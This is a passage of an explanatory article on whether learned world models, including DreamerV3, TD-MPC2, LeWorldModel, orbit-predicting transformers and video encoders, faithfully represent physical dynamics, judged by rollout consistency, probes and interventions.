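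They used three simple simulated tasks. In Pendulum the agent swings a pole upright by twisting it, in CartPole it does so by pushing the cart that carries the pole, and in Reacher it brings the tip of a two-jointed arm to a target. All three systems are deterministic, and three to six numbers fully describe the state of each. They trained every model separately on the true state and on images, with four random seeds for each.

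### Latent rollout consistency

Their measure, *latent rollout consistency* (LRC), extends the commuting test to many steps. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task and then did the following:

1. Encode the start of an episode.
2. Feed the recorded actions into the predictor for H steps, without any new observations. This gives a predicted latent state, ẑ.
3. Encode what had actually happened by step H. This gives z.
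4. Compare the two over all episodes:

LRC(H) = 1 − Σ‖z − ẑ‖² / Σ‖z − z̄‖²

Here z̄ is the average of z over the episodes. A perfect prediction scores 100%, always predicting the average scores 0%, and anything worse is negative.

The table gives results for CartPole. In the last two rows, the model received one image at a time and the true velocities of the cart and pole. It received the velocities only when encoding an observation, so the predictor had to compute them itself during a rollout.

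| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| TD-MPC2 | Image and velocities | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel | Image and velocities | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

TD-MPC2 earned almost as much reward from an image and velocities as from the true state, although after 30 steps its predictions were barely better than predicting the average. Thirty steps is less than a second of simulated time (the paper gives both 0.6 and 0.3 seconds). LeWorldModel made accurate predictions but earned a low reward.

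TD-MPC2 can succeed this way because it doesn't depend on long rollouts. By default it plans three steps ahead, uses a learned value estimate for everything after that, and receives a new image after each action. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks compensate for errors in the predictor. LeWorldModel has no such networks, so its planner depends entirely on rollouts, and swinging the pole up takes more than 30 steps.

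A low reward can also come from the planner. LeWorldModel's planner normally scores a plan by its final predicted state, although the agent may carry out only the first part before planning again. In *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, Vesessook and Yang found that scoring the state at the end of that first part restored performance on Push-T and Two-Room. Final-state scoring can't explain the low reward in the table, because Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider scored plans by adding up the distance from the goal over the whole plan.

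*world2vec* (2026) reports an even larger mismatch on Reacher. One LeWorldModel had an LRC of 95.2% after one second but earned a reward of only 21 and reached 14.7% of goals 25 steps away. Another, trained on the data released with LeWorldModel, had an LRC of 0.0% but succeeded 81.6% of the time under the original test conditions. Its LRC was low because the test episodes differed from its training data. An LRC therefore applies only to the episodes used to measure it, and a model can fail on those while working well in the states its planner visits.

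### Missing velocities

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested what the latent states contained by training small networks to predict the physical variables from them. They expressed each error as a percentage of the error from a network trained on shuffled answers. Position errors were usually 0–7%, while velocity errors were 3–22%. Velocity errors were much higher for models trained on images than for those trained on the true state.

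This could explain poor rollouts, since the predictor needs the pole's velocity and the encoder may lose it. The researchers therefore gave the CartPole models the true velocities along with the images. This table shows LRC after 10 steps. TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel received three successive images here, while DreamerV3 received one at a time and kept its own memory of earlier ones.

| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWorldModel |
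|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 95.2% | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| Images | 63.8% | 29.6% | 96.7% |
| Images and velocities | 37.9% | 80.8% | 99.6% |

For TD-MPC2, the velocities closed most of the gap at 10 steps, but its rollouts still went wrong soon afterwards (see the first table). Removing images had little further effect on TD-MPC2. With one image instead of three and no velocities, its LRC was 27.7%, while LeWorldModel's fell to 79.4%. The velocity error rose to about 130% for both models.

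Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider write that adding velocities had no effect on DreamerV3, but their figures show its LRC falling from 63.8% to 37.9%. They suggest this may have happened because the velocities reached the part of the network that encodes observations but not the part that predicts ahead, creating a possible mismatch between the two.

### Scrambled coordinates

A model can also fail when its input contains everything it needs. In another CartPole experiment, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the images with a scrambled version of the five state variables. For example, we could replace a position of 1 and a velocity of 3 with their sum and difference, 4 and −2, and then shrink negative numbers to a fifth of their size, which gives 4 and −0.4. Anyone who knows the steps can reverse them, so no information is lost.

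The scrambles used one to three layers. Each layer mixed all five numbers linearly, and a nonlinear step between layers shrank negative numbers to a fifth of their value. LeWorldModel solved the task with the raw state and with one layer of mixing, but failed with two or three. Its LRC fell along with its reward. One layer is a linear mixture, so the failures began with the first nonlinear step. The error in reading positions from the latent state also rose, from about 0.5% with one layer to more than 1.5% with two.

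Images are a far more complicated function of the state than these scrambles. This experiment therefore suggests that supplying velocities or other missing variables won't be enough unless training can also find coordinates in which the dynamics are easy to predict.

### Faithful or merely self-consistent

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the models "solves the task by actually faithfully modeling the dynamics of the environment". That conclusion fits the models trained on images much better than those trained on the true state, for which it is too strong, since their own version of LeWorldModel solved CartPole with an LRC of 99.9%.

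Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider call a model faithful if it meets the commuting condition and no two states of the environment share a latent state. The second requirement rules out coarse-graining. By this definition, the robot that ignored the television would have an unfaithful model, however well it predicted its own position. The requirement makes sense for their purpose, because they want one model to serve every task that anyone could define on the state. The argument for coarse models doesn't depend on it, and a model that drops information hasn't failed for that reason alone.

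A low LRC is a more serious problem, because LRC compares the predictor with the model's own encoder. If the description is self-consistent and deterministic, the predictor should be able to predict whatever the encoder keeps. For CartPole, the results from the true state show that accurate prediction was possible.

The score doesn't identify which network causes the errors, though. In one test, the researchers planned with an exact CartPole simulator and added noise only to the encoded state. LRC collapsed even though the simulator was exact, because errors in the starting state grew during the rollout. The reward could still stay high. The test episodes may also have been unfamiliar to DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, which learned from their own attempts at the task instead of random actions. But the versions trained on the true state did well on the same episodes, so unfamiliarity can't be the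 whole explanation.

LRC also needs changes before it can test stochastic models. A perfect forecast of a fair coin toss gives each side a probability of 50%, and the average of that forecast has an LRC of 0%. A latent state that contains only a fixed background can have an LRC of 100%. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider recognise that high consistency is not sufficient, so they also test what the latent state contains. They describe their results as counterexamples to the assumption that successful control implies an accurate model. They leave open whether other models, or stochastic and more complex environments, would give the same results.

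*Imagined Rollouts are Kinematic, Not Dynamic* (Schäfer, Moller and colleagues, 2026) argues that world models' rollouts tend to continue a motion without accounting for the forces that change it. The researchers measured how far imagined motion departed from a simple formula for motion, and found that this departure stayed flat even when a change in friction made the agent's reward collapse.

### Predicting orbits without gravity

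Astronomy has an example of the same distinction. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that also applies to other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer that predicts orbits learns anything like Newton's account.

They trained a network with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the next positions from a list of past ones. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the same measure as LRC for a single quantity.

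Accurate predictions don't reveal which variables the network uses, so Vafa and colleagues devised an *inductive bias probe*. It relies on the fact that a learner with only a few examples has to guess the rest, and those guesses show which situations it treats as alike. The probe works as follows:

1. Choose the state that the network may have learned. For orbits, this is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
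2. Invent a small dataset whose answers depend only on this state.
3. Train the network a little further on that dataset and record its predictions for new cases.
4. Repeat with many invented datasets, then check whether cases with similar states get related predictions and cases with different states do not.

The orbit experiment used 100 invented datasets. The network often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

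They also trained the network further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, then searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The formula could use the two masses, m₁ and m₂, and the distance r between them. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r². The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and one of these formulas was cos(cos(2.19m₁)). When they applied the same method to a model that received the true state, the search found Newton's law every time.

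Part of this failure may come from the choice of state. The true force on a planet is proportional to its mass, but the mass cancels out of the acceleration, so the orbit contains almost no information about it. Encoding the mass would hardly help a network that only has to predict positions, so omitting it is correct for a coarse model. The same reasoning doesn't justify omitting the distance, as three of the five formulas do, because the network needs the distance to predict the orbit from forces.

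Vafa and colleagues found a clearer example of a coarse state in the board game Othello. They trained networks on lists of moves, and about 90% of each network's top predictions were legal. When they trained a network further to draw the board, the board it drew often had misplaced pieces but exactly the right set of legal moves. The probe also showed that networks tended to group together different boards that had the same legal moves.

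Those groups suit the training task of predicting the next move. But they are not self-consistent, because two boards can allow the same moves now and different ones after the next turn. A network that predicts well throughout a game must therefore retain more than the current list of legal moves, even if it relies mainly on that list when it learns something new.

### From Kepler to Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked whether changing the network's design would lead it to learn Newton's variables, and identified three obstacles.

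The first was how the network received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, chosen at random before training. The lists for neighbouring bins therefore started out no more alike than those for distant bins. When Liu and colleagues used a linear read-out to recover the coordinates from the trained network's lists, they got an R² of only 0.86. They argue that without an accurate map the network can't compute distances or forces. But the network's predictions were extremely accurate, so it may have stored the map in a nonlinear form, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

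Replacing the bins with continuous coordinates caused a second problem. Small errors grew during a rollout, so the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew away. Adding noise to the past positions during training taught the network to correct such errors.

The network still preferred ellipses to forces, because it received too much history. For small time steps, Newton's laws need only the last two positions:

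r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The acceleration, a(t), depends on the planet's distance and direction from the sun. A network limited to two positions has to calculate something like it. One that can see a hundred can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues used linear read-outs to look for both sets of variables, with these approximate R² values:

| Positions the network can use | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
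|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

The network with the longer history predicted more accurately, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the ellipse being less sensitive to noise. Choosing between the two networks by prediction error would therefore mean choosing the one without an accurate representation of force.

The two descriptions are equally self-consistent for a lone planet. If the sun's mass is known, the planet's position and velocity determine its ellipse, and the ellipse and the planet's place and direction of travel on it determine its position and velocity. The descriptions differ when something else acts on the planet. If another star passed by, for example, the ellipse would keep changing, but a model based on forces would only need one more force. Liu and colleagues speculate that such a model would work better in unfamiliar conditions.

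Their experiment was also easier than the original. Every planet orbited the same sun, so a planet's position alone determined its acceleration, and the network didn't have to infer any masses. They tested for variables inside the network, while Vafa and colleagues tested how a network learned new tasks. Their results show that a simple change in design can produce a precise representation of force, but not that the resulting network would pass the original probe.

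### Physical variables inside video models

Researchers know which variables to look for with orbits, but it is less clear what a network trained on ordinary video should represent. In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained read-outs on every layer of the encoders of V-JEPA 2 and the pixel-predicting VideoMAE-v2 to find where different kinds of information became available.

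About a third of the way through the three V-JEPA 2 encoders, the accuracy of read-outs at distinguishing possible videos from impossible ones jumped from near 50% to between 85% and 95%. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and then declined towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 showed a similar transition, but smaller versions didn't do so reliably. *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (2026) found a peak at the fifth of twelve layers in another VideoMAE network, so this information may often be found in the middle layers.

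Joseph and colleagues used simulated videos of a rolling ball and found that the early layers encoded speed, but read-outs could recover the direction of motion only from about a third of the way through the network. Suppressing the network's comparisons between nearby places and moments at that depth reduced the R² for direction from 0.97 to 0.14. It also reduced accuracy on impossible videos from 78.3% to 61.7%, but hardly affected object recognition in photographs. This is stronger evidence than a read-out alone, because it shows that the same computation supports both the encoding of direction and performance on impossible videos.

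Direction was spread over 40 to 50 independent features of the latent state, whereas a physics simulator would store each variable as one number. Changing one of these features barely altered the direction decoded by a read-out, but changing all of them brought it within half a degree of the target. The features for direction overlapped with those for recognising impossible events no more than expected by chance.

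Joseph and colleagues conclude that the networks use distributed representations suited to particular tasks instead of compact, reusable variables. The evidence for distributed representations is strong, but it doesn't rule out a self-consistent coarse description, because self-consistency depends on what information the latent state contains, not on how many numbers store it. The lack of overlap is weaker evidence against reuse, because even a physics simulator might store an object's direction of motion separately from a record that something impossible had happened. Joseph and colleagues also studied only encoders, so their results don't show whether a predictor could predict how these variables change over time.

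### What a successful agent must have found

An agent that balances a pole needs some information about how the pole is moving, but that information may be in its policy, its value estimates or the latest images. The theorem of Richens and colleagues doesn't apply, because balancing a pole is a single goal. TD-MPC2 can therefore earn high reward on CartPole even though its rollouts are poor.

A network that predicts accurately can discard less, because it must distinguish situations that lead to different outcomes. But it only has to do so for the kinds of situation in its test data, and only as far ahead as it is tested. Different networks can also predict accurately using different variables, as the two orbit networks show. To find out which variables a network's predictions depend on, researchers could change a candidate variable inside the network, such as the pole's velocity, and check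 whether the rest of the rollout changes as it would in the simulator.
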